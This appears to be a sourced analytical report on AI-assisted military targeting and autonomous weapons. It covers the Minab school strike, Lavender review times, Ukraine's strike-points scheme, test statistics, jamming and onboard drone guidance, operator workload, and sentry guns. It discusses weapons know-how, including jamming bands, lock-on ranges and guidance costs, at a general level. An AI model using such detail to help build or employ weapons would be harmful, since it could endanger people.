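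No published inquiry has shown that AI played a part. A preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who built the target list. They think software would probably have caught the error, since satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school.

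Klare considers AI's role unclear. He cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Both accounts could be true, since software may have ranked an entry that people had mislabelled long before.

The Pentagon's full findings could settle the matter. Lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by mid-September, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The UN-commissioned experts cited there concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States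 had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, which the White House rejects. Their first conclusion rules out a stray missile, but the published summary does not explain how the building became a target.

Tempo could have contributed to the strike on the school even if no machine chose the target. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If five reviewers split 1,000 targets over 48 hours, they would have 14.4 minutes for each. That is enough time for an internet search, but a reviewer whose file describes a military compound has little reason to do one, especially with hundreds of files left to check.

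An earlier case is just as hard to interpret. After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, Airwars reports. Together, these statements link Maven to strikes that harmed a civilian, but they do not show that the software mislabelled anything.

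### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known dispute over review time concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Kreps (2025) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that the data Gospel uses is not publicly known, though experts suggest drone feeds, intercepted communications and patterns of behaviour. Another system, Lavender, gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to the reporting that made it public.

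Most of the detail comes from two investigations that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in November 2023 and April 2024, both based on unnamed intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correctly identified, and the army then approved the list for wide use. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, often only to confirm that the target was a man. They said the army at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior militant.

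Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 41 hours if five reviewers split the work. At 7.2 minutes each, the same five would need 888 hours, or 37 days. If the error rate in the sample held for the entire list, about 3,700 of the people on it were misidentified.

One of the officers said staff felt judged by how many targets they produced, and another said superiors kept demanding more. Several years earlier, according to Israel's former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi, such software had helped the army go from producing about 50 new targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day.

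The Israeli army disputes this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers might attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition, and require officers to weigh the expected civilian harm case by case. These rules do not establish how long the examinations took, and Abraham's anonymous sources cannot establish it for the army as a whole. The army has not published logs of the reviews, which would help answer the question.

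Kahn and colleagues think the attention to seconds is misplaced. They argue that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted, that is, Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote that cites a single newspaper article. One of Abraham's own sources gives it some support, explaining that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold.

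The threshold probably mattered more than the review time, if the reviews were as thin as the officers said. A reviewer who checks only whether a target is male will approve every man the software wrongly marked, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. A stricter threshold would have kept some of those men off the list. But extra time helps a reviewer who has the evidence and authority to reject a name, and a commander who accepts a loose threshold has a greater need for such a reviewer.

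Kreps reports that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds to similar systems, and she proposes a common standard. Forces could act immediately on high-confidence identifications, a person would review medium-confidence ones, and low-confidence ones would require more intelligence. This would make allied practice more predictable. But the threshold for immediate action would also determine which targets a person reviews, so a commander short of targets could gain more by lowering it than by hurrying reviewers.

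### Points for strikes

Ukraine's military has gone further than most in rewarding units for measured output. Drone units upload video of their strikes, officials verify it, and the units receive points they can exchange for drones and other equipment in an online market. In 2025, destroying a tank earned about 40 points. The government raised the reward for killing a soldier from two points to six and later to twelve because it wanted crews to target infantry.

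The scheme sends equipment to the units that use it best and gives headquarters verified data on what works. But it also illustrates Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal. Soldiers told the BBC that some units argued over who had made a hit, or struck vehicles that were already disabled, to collect the points. A second hit on a wrecked tank raises the score and uses up a drone without doing the enemy further harm.

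People fly most of these drones, so the scheme is evidence about incentives, not automation. But if units earned their equipment with strikes, they would have an obvious reason to welcome software that found more targets. The designers can also reward restraint. Ukraine has reportedly offered 120 points for capturing a Russian soldier alive, ten times the value of killing one, because it can exchange prisoners. A targeting staff could likewise get credit for each wrong target it removes from a list, provided someone checks the removals as carefully as Ukraine checks its videos.

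### The triage trap

Faster selection can affect both what a commander sees and how long the commander looks at it. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes software that searches the data, discards most of it and presents one "best" target. The commander can approve or refuse that target, but never learns of the other possible targets or of other explanations for what the sensors detected. The triage trap differs from automation bias, in which people rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants and give too little weight to alternatives that are on the screen. Telling officers to be more sceptical may help with automation bias, but it cannot help them consider alternatives that the software has already removed.

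Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's software was watching hotel cameras for a man who slipped out of a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. Because he did not fit the patterns the model had learned, the software moved that camera down the list and others up. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk only after a different sensor suggested that he had left. An enemy can exploit such gaps. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real equipment and the attacking side lost about half its force.

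One exercise and some second-hand accounts show that the trap can occur, but not how often. A direct test would give two staffs the same raw data, give only one of them a ranked list, and count the valid targets and civilian sites each overlooked. The staff without the list might well do worse. CSIS recounts that before Maven, drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Those analysts also missed most of what the sensors had recorded.

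Talbert accepts machine speed in missile defence and wants delay only where a mistake is irreversible. He proposes that the person who finds a target should not authorise the strike. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. Before a strike, the decision-maker should state in one sentence why the target qualifies. Doctrine should also require the software to display alternative targets and explanations, which is the only one of these measures that addresses the options the software leaves out. Talbert concedes that the measures require time and staff, and that people under pressure will find ways around them.

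The main reply is that software frees time for judgement. Stanley makes a version of this argument, and CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but does not measure rigour. By Cukor's percentages, an analyst on a ten-hour shift spends 3 per cent of the time, or 18 minutes, on analysis and the rest gathering data. If software halves the time spent gathering data, it frees 291 minutes. A staff could then analyse the same number of targets for about 17 times as long each, or handle nearly twice as many targets and analyse each for as little time as before.

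The software allows either choice, and a force that wants 1,000 decisions an hour is likely to make the second. Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, warns that staffs that speed up their work before agreeing on the problem will only carry out misaligned decisions faster.

A force could keep some speed and some careful review by sorting the easy cases from the hard ones. Suppose that 900 of a day's 1,000 targets are routine and take two minutes each. Five reviewers with a total of 7,200 minutes a day would then have 54 minutes for each of the other 100. At 5,000 targets with the same mix, the routine cases alone would take 9,000 minutes, more than the reviewers have. The sorting also has to be right. The compound in Minab had been on file as a military site for years, so a staff that sorted its targets this way would probably have classed it as routine.

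## Reliability, testing and jammed radio links

If the UN-commissioned experts are right that the school building in Minab was the intended point of impact, the weapon hit where it was aimed, and an engineer would call it reliable. But "reliable" has three meanings, and a weapon that is reliable in one sense can be mistaken for one that is reliable in all three.

### Working, being right and being predictable

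Equipment is reliable when the motor runs, the guidance steers and the warhead explodes. A decision is reliable when it is usually correct, so that the weapon hits valid targets and nothing else. A weapon is predictable when it does what its commander expected, where and when the commander expected it.

When USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, the missile worked properly, but the decision to fire it was wrong. A weapon's choice of target can also be defensible but unexpected. If a commander sends a drone to attack a fuel truck, for example, it may hit a nearby rocket launcher instead. The launcher may be a more valuable target, but the commander may have scouts beside it.

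The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian strike on abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where the crew believed a Russian drone team had moved in. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones there, so the crew sent a Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot locked it onto one building and handed over control. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but carried on and exploded against the wall. It worked as its crew expected, but it remained unclear whether the blast harmed any Russian soldiers, so the hit doesn't show whether the crew had picked the right building.

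Percentages can hide the same gap. Suppose a force launches 100 drones, of which 90 reach the target area and 72 hit the object their software has locked onto. Nine of those 72 objects are decoys or civilian vans. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise that 90 per cent of its drones arrive and that 80 per cent of those hit the object they lock onto, and both figures would be the same if 30 of the objects were vans.

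The U.S. Department of Defense's weapons directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, jamming, decoys and human mistakes. It separately defines "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The separate term is useful because a failure rate alone would count a drone that crashes in a field the same as one that hits a bus.

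### What a clean test record can prove

Let p be the chance that a weapon fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

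p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, testers can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent. A weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time would still get through 300 trials without a failure about once in 20 attempts. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so testers need 473 trials to support a claim of "below 1 per cent".

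The stricter claim matters when a force uses weapons in great numbers. Ukraine's armed forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. If 1 per cent of 200,000 drones attacked the wrong target, there would be 2,000 wrong attacks a month, compared with 20 if the rate were 1 in 10,000.

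Whether a force can afford the trials depends on the weapon's price. The Kyiv Independent reports that a radio-controlled attack drone can cost as little as $350, while Molloy puts air defence missiles at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars each. The table assumes that every trial destroys the weapon.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost at $350 each | Cost at $1 million each |
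|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent | 30 | $10,500 | $30 million |
| Below 1 per cent | 300 | $105,000 | $300 million |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1.05 million | $3 billion |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $10.5 million | $30 billion |

Simulation is much cheaper than live testing, and the Pentagon wants testers to use it whenever feasible. A computer can run 30,000 simulated attacks, but the bound then applies to the simulated world, which has only the weather, traffic and enemy behaviour the programmers thought to include.

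The bound also covers only the kinds of failure that could have occurred in the trials. Three hundred launches in which the motor worked are no evidence about target recognition. A weapon tested against 300 tanks and no buses has no chance to attack a bus by mistake, so a test of its decisions has to include many things it should not attack.

### From the test range to the front

The New York Times watched the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics test its Underdog, a small module that lets a drone finish an attack by itself. A pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a black SUV and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived, and he took over again just before it would have hit the car. The driver tried for half an hour to shake off the drone and failed. But the test took place in daylight, against a slow car with no other traffic around it and no branches or power lines in the way. Another hundred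 dives at that SUV would count as a hundred trials in the formula, but they would provide little evidence of how the module would perform against a truck weaving through traffic at dusk.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, doubt that the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, was trained on enough data for a weapon that will probably kill people. Its algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames, which they calculate is less than ten hours of footage at the speed of a cinema film. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because the range of situations covered matters more than the number of frames. The developers probably chose the stills with care, and 800,000 different scenes would contain far more variety than ten hours of film.

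Even a realistic test goes out of date, because the enemy adapts. The GMLRS, an American guided rocket that Ukraine fires, hit its target nearly 70 per cent of the time in 2022, around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 per cent in 2025. The figures come from Ukraine's armed forces via the British think tank RUSI, as reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russian air defences had improved, and jamming disrupted the satellite navigation that such rockets partly rely on. A sample of 300 launches in 2022 with 210 hits would have given a statistically sound estimate of between about 65 and 75 per cent, but that estimate would have been useless three years later.

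CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target-recognition models need constant retraining as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. NORDA's software had reached its fifth version by summer 2025. Retraining can alter how a model treats images it used to classify correctly, so earlier trials and legal reviews no longer fully apply to the new version. The American directive requires new tests after changes, and also requires that forces can reprogram the algorithms rapidly.

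Frequent updates leave less time to test each version. With a new version every four weeks, testers need about 11 failure-free trials a day to reach 300 before the next one arrives, and more than 1,000 a day to reach 30,000.

At 200,000 drones a month, combat could supply 30,000 flights in less than five days. But crews know least about the flights that depend most on onboard guidance, because an attack drone destroys itself and its crew can't see what it hit if a jammer has cut the video. At Borysivka, the crew knew what their drone had hit only because a second drone was filming.

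### Many small errors or one large one

People make many mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at once. If a thousand crews each have an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, they will make about ten errors in total. If a thousand weapons share the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes them all attack the wrong target, the average is also ten, but the actual number of errors will be either zero or a thousand.

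| | A thousand independent crews | A thousand weapons with one possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no errors | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of more than 20 errors | less than 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of 1,000 errors | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

Although the averages do not differ, a force that judges by everyday experience will prefer the software because it goes wrong far less often, and may keep preferring it until the flaw appears.

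Testing may miss the flaw if it appears only under certain conditions, such as snow or a new camouflage pattern. If no trial includes those conditions, every copy passes. Testing 300 copies once each is no more likely to reveal the flaw than testing one copy 300 times.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. The people who reviewed the Minab target worked from the same outdated file, and the watch team on Gettysburg shared a false picture of the sky. Shared software also has an advantage, since engineers who find a fault can correct it in every weapon at once, while a thousand crews each need retraining. Although it takes more time, a force can limit the damage from a software fault by installing an update on 50 weapons first, or by launching in small groups so that someone can stop further launches after the first wrong hit.

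By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 Underdog modules. The New York Times mentions no shared flaw in them, but a flaw in a software version that most of them ran would have much wider effects than any one crew's mistake. An enemy will also look for such flaws. Russian specialists have taken apart a damaged Bumblebee, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to make it hard to reverse-engineer. If an opponent found a paint pattern that confused the software, it could put the pattern on all its vehicles and cause errors deliberately.

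### How jamming moves guidance on board

The most common strike weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies using goggles that show the view from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio, and a jammer blocks the signal by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 m, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also frequently cut off Ukrainian drones. At 60 km/h, a drone needs 12 to 18 seconds to cross the last 200 to 300 m, which is when the pilot most needs control.

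Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth also block the signal as a drone descends. By the horizon formula for ships' radar, a pilot with a 5 m antenna on flat ground loses contact with a drone 20 km away once it drops below about 7 m. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, and in that time a truck at 64 km/h travels 36 to 53 m.

Onboard guidance removes the need for a radio link in this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, places a marker over the target on the screen and flips a switch. In the module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then follows the target's image and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps updating the target's outline.

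The pilot must lock on before the jammer cuts the link. NORDA's early modules could attack from 400 m, which left only 100 m outside a 300 m jamming zone, or six seconds of flight at 60 km/h. By summer 2025 they could lock on from 2,000 m. The longer range gives the crew more time to lock on, but it also lengthens the time between the human decision and the explosion. At the same speed, the drone flies for two minutes after a lock at 2,000 m, compared with 24 seconds after one at 400 m. If a civilian walks up to the target in those two minutes, the pilot can break off the attack only if the link still works.

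But militaries can respond to jamming without automating, by protecting the pilot's link. Molloy, who interviewed 38 soldiers, officials and engineers, reports that Ukrainian and Russian drones used two main bands in 2023, around 868 and 915 MHz, and had spread across 300 to 1,200 MHz by 2025. There are too few jammers to cover that whole range. One interviewee told Molloy that crews often send one drone to destroy the jammer before the rest follow.

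Drones can also trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect, so a person keeps control until impact. But the spool is heavy, and the cable catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, such drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

Onboard guidance is now much cheaper than a long cable. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500. The Fourth Law's guidance modules sold for around $70 in late 2025, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). A $350 drone therefore costs about $420 with onboard guidance and about $2,850 with 50 km of cable, although shorter flights need less cable. In EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, The Fourth Law's founder claims that more and more units are switching to onboard guidance for this reason.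 He sells the modules, but the prices make his claim plausible.

### Hit rates and who counted them

The benefit of onboard guidance is hard to establish because most of the figures come from people who build, sell or fly the drones. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 per cent. In the same study, published in early 2025, CSIS concluded that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

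CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though its own ranges allow anything from 3.5-fold to eightfold. It adds that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That is consistent with the success rates, since a crew needs about eight drones per hit on average at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But success here means landing within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so a drone that hits a tank without stopping it still counts.

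Jajcay, who served with a Ukrainian drone team, wrote in War on the Rocks that by his own count 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target. If that is the fair starting point, an improvement to 75 per cent is less than a doubling. He had no commercial interest in the figure, but it covers only one team. It is also dated, since AI guidance reached FPV drones on a large scale only after his tour, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

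| Type of drone | Reported success | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV, most missions | 10–15 per cent | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Piloted FPV, highly skilled pilots | 30–50 per cent | CSIS, from its interviews |
| FPV sorties of one team | 43 per cent | Jajcay's own count, in War on the Rocks |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80 per cent | CSIS, from its interviews |
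| Bumblebee | Over 70 per cent | Its maker's sales pamphlet |

The New York Times investigation, which DroneXL (2026) summarises, made the Bumblebee figure public. The pamphlet also mentions more than 1,000 combat flights. If the maker had counted them all, sampling error would be only about three percentage points. The main uncertainty is which flights the maker counted and what it called a hit.

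Sceptics doubt the high numbers. The Strategist's *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow’s autonomy* (2026) argues that many of these systems are improvised, with a small computer imitating a pilot's thumb movements, and that they are easily confused and often less accurate than a skilled human. A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, whose job is integrating such weapons, told the New York Times much the same.

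A skilled pilot could aim better than an onboard system and still hit less often if the radio link is unreliable. Suppose the pilot hits 80 per cent of the time when the link holds, but it holds on only 40 per cent of flights. The pilot then hits on 32 per cent of all flights. An onboard system that hits 60 per cent of the time when it keeps its lock, and keeps it on 90 per cent of flights, hits on 54 per cent. The pilot would do better if the link held on more than about 68 per cent of flights, so better radios could reverse the ranking without any change in the software.

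Jamming can't explain every miss, however. Fibre-optic drones are immune to it, yet Army Technology reports that they may fail to hit their targets as much as 80 per cent of the time. It cites no data, but if the figure is roughly right, snagged cables, pilot error and a lack of suitable targets account for many failures.

The largest official figure can't be used to work out a hit rate. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* reports about 820,000 targets hit in 2025, which is 34 per cent of the 2.4 million drones implied by Molloy's monthly average. But a reusable bomber can hit many targets, several drones may hit the same one, and some of the lost drones may never have attacked anything.

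A fair trial would be inexpensive. Crews in one sector could receive drones with or without the module at random and record every launch, including those that failed. A hundred launches of each type would be enough to distinguish 43 per cent from 75 per cent.

### Keeping a target and choosing a new one

All these figures mix the ability to keep a lock on a target a person has picked with the ability to choose what to attack. A weapon that only keeps a lock is semi-autonomous under the American directive. Russia's Tyuvik drone is of this kind, according to its developers. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites them as saying that operators determine the target and the drone then strikes it by itself.

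The difference between a weapon that follows a person's choice of target and one that makes its own becomes blurred when a drone loses its lock. Say the target is a truck that drives behind a row of trees. If a truck comes out at the far end two seconds later, it is almost certainly the same one. If the drone loses sight of it for a minute near a crossroads where five similar trucks are waiting, software that picks the best match may be right only one time in five. The designer sets how long the drone may search and how close a match must be. Looser settings produce more hits, but they gradually shift the choice of target from the person to the software.

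A force that scores its drones by hits per launch will favour looser settings, because an aborted attack counts as a miss. The American directive, however, requires a weapon that cannot stay within its operator's intentions to end the attack or get further input. A drone that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must end the attack.

Some Ukrainian software already does more than keep a lock on a target. The company X-Drone has trained drones to find a stationary object, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. DroneXL reports that the company's quadcopters can also attack soldiers with or without a human decision. A remote pilot can abort an attack that the software has selected, but if communications fail, the drone could find and attack targets on its own. It is unclear whether this has happened. Wood and colleagues treat such a fallback as a separate class of "last mile"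 autonomy because the weapon acts by itself only when the connection breaks, though on a heavily jammed front that could be most of the time.

Drones with last-mile targeting were still a minority at the end of 2025. DroneXL describes the feature as standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet by that October, but the New York Times found in December that drones under full human control were far more abundant. The available evidence supports the Times, since NORDA's 50,000 modules and X-Drone's 30,000 weapons together would cover less than two weeks of Ukraine's drone use, though other firms also make such systems.

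The share has probably grown since. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone with a range of more than 200 km, can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Janes does not report how often a person had picked the target first.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, states that nobody has fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. A few pages later it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so even specialists have trouble saying what counts as fully autonomous. DroneXL found that Ukraine limits autonomy in its long-range strikes by deliberately leaving the choice of target to people, because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

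## Endurance, staffing and weapons that wait

A drone can circle for longer than one person can watch its images attentively. A force can rotate the watchers, which takes more people, or have software do the watching. Long missions and short staffing therefore both favour automation, though much more for some jobs than for others.

### How attention fades on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more radar blips the longer their watch went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, as the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts.

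Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report the skip. Some watched for two hours, some for one, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, a break at that point fully restored it. Some of the two-hour watchers also had to wait for a telephone message. Waiting lowered their performance, but they improved sharply once the message came and urged them to try harder.

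Later studies found that at least half of the eventual loss in vigilance occurs within 15 minutes. People also miss more signals when signals are rare, which is a problem for a sentry who may wait months for a real intruder.

Still, the decline often reflects greater caution more than reduced alertness. In many experiments, observers could tell signals from background as well as before but had become less willing to report doubtful ones, so they also raised fewer false alarms. Some of that caution is welcome if a report can lead to a shot. When people had to monitor between six and 36 sources at once, the decline was small or absent even after several hours, although they missed some signals throughout. A force can also rotate its watchkeepers. Half an hour on and half an hour off would prevent most of the decline Mackworth found, but it would require two people for each screen.

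Rotation helps less if everyone is short of sleep. *Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety*, a systematic review of research on military pilots, cites data in which more than 60 per cent reported moderate to severe fatigue on operations. Fatigue played a part in up to 20 per cent of incidents. These figures are for pilots in cockpits. Drone crews on the ground can hand over mid-flight and go to bed, though night shifts disturb their sleep too.

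*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports a small simulator experiment in which twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Sometimes an operator who was not busy with anything else failed to notice that a drone needed help, such as one circling over a target the operator had forgotten to attack. The resulting delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was dealing with another drone. Each session lasted only 30 minutes, so long hours cannot explain the lapses.

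### How many vehicles one person can run

Engineers call the number of vehicles that one person can run the fan-out. If a vehicle can operate alone for a time NT and then needs attention for a time IT, then

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each vehicle can run by itself for nine minutes after one minute of an operator's attention, the operator can run ten vehicles, attending to one while the other nine run alone. If each can run by itself for 59 minutes, the operator can run 60, but each vehicle gets one minute of attention an hour instead of six.

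The formula assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent, that none has to wait, and that the operator never pauses. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That limit would cut ten vehicles to seven and sixty to 42. Waiting also cuts the number, because nobody is properly running a vehicle while it waits. Their version of the formula adds the waiting time to IT, so an average wait of one minute would reduce ten vehicles to between five and six, and sixty to about thirty.

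In their experiment, waiting lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with this software, operators overlooked drones whose plans needed changing. The percentages are rough because only three people tested each version.

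The assumption that drones need attention independently of one another is also less likely to hold in combat. If ten drones reach a defended area together and each needs a minute of the operator's attention, the last one waits nine minutes; with sixty drones, it waits 59. The average workload may still look fine because the operator had nothing to do for the previous hour. But a commander who has seen such a delay once will be tempted to let the drones act without waiting for the operator.

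Measured limits on how many robots one person can control are mostly modest. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports user studies in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve. In pilot studies of inspection drones for *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed a person's attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, one person could run about seven drones.

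Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that no single number of drones per operator fits every task, and that sudden changes in the number matter as well as the total. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Accuracy fell when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, but smaller increases made little difference. An operator who takes over a colleague's drones mid-mission faces a similar jump.

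Commanding robots in groups gets around these limits. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In a 2021 exercise at a US Army training site, a trained commander in a virtual-reality headset picked tactics, such as surveying a building, and software could choose the robots to carry them out. Of 12,181 estimates of the commander's workload, 3.2 per cent counted as overload.

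But the organisers had made identification easy. Printed tags stood in for fighters, bombs and civilians, and a robot that read a tag looked up what it represented, so the commander never had to judge whether a figure in a doorway was a fighter. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found that group commands allow larger teams but make it harder to observe and direct any one machine. That difficulty hardly matters when the swarm is photographing rooftops, but it is serious when each machine is about to fire at a different target.

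### Sentry guns that call a person

The sentry gun is the clearest case of a machine bought because it doesn't sleep. "Human soldiers can easily fall asleep," a spokesman for Samsung Techwin, which made South Korea's SGR-A1, said in 2010. Stilwell, who quotes him on the website We Are The Mighty, places the gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, but SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) reports that the army never fielded it there, where the 1953 armistice bans such weapons. According to SIPRI, the army tested the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq and had since retired it.

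SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, found only three models of sentry gun in the world. They detect people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, although the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. When the SGR-A1 detected someone, it alerted an operator, who could watch and speak to the person through its cameras and audio equipment before deciding whether to fire.

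The SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly needed at least two people per robot, an operator and a commander. On eight-hour shifts that makes six people a day, as many as a guard post with two soldiers. The gun keeps those people out of rifle range and spares them from having to watch continuously, but it reduces staffing only if one pair can cover several guns.

DODAAM originally designed another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, to detect, warn and shoot without a human operator. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. By 2017, according to DODAAM, every user had chosen that mode.

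The buyers wanted a machine that could keep watch without a break, and they could have one and still leave the decision to shoot to a person. DODAAM put the range of the gun's sensors at 3 km by day, and an intruder on foot takes minutes to cross that distance, which leaves time to wake somebody up. South Korea's later purchases also point towards automated watching. *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*, by Dominguez and Cazalet, describes two border systems built for round-the-clock surveillance.

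### The age of a launch decision

Loitering munitions such as the Harpy, which searches a wide area for radars (Scharre, 2018), can work without calling an operator. The crew aims such a weapon at an area instead of a chosen target. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) explains that people set the area, the search time and the category of target in advance.

Britain's Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles, and it reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Before launch, the operator has to judge whether civilians or friendly forces in that area are at risk. The missile's flight is short, so that judgement is still recent when it strikes. A loitering munition may circle for hours before it attacks, by which time the operator's judgement may be hours old.

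A simple model shows how quickly that judgement becomes unreliable. Suppose the area is free of civilians at launch and they then arrive at random, once every two hours on average (an illustrative rate). The chance that nobody has arrived after t hours is e^(−t/2).

| Time since launch | Distance a person could walk at 5 km/h | Distance a truck could drive at 40 km/h | Chance that no civilian has arrived |
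|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 170 m | 1.3 km | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 830 m | 6.7 km | 92% |
| 1 hour | 5 km | 40 km | 61% |
| 6 hours | 30 km | 240 km | 5% |

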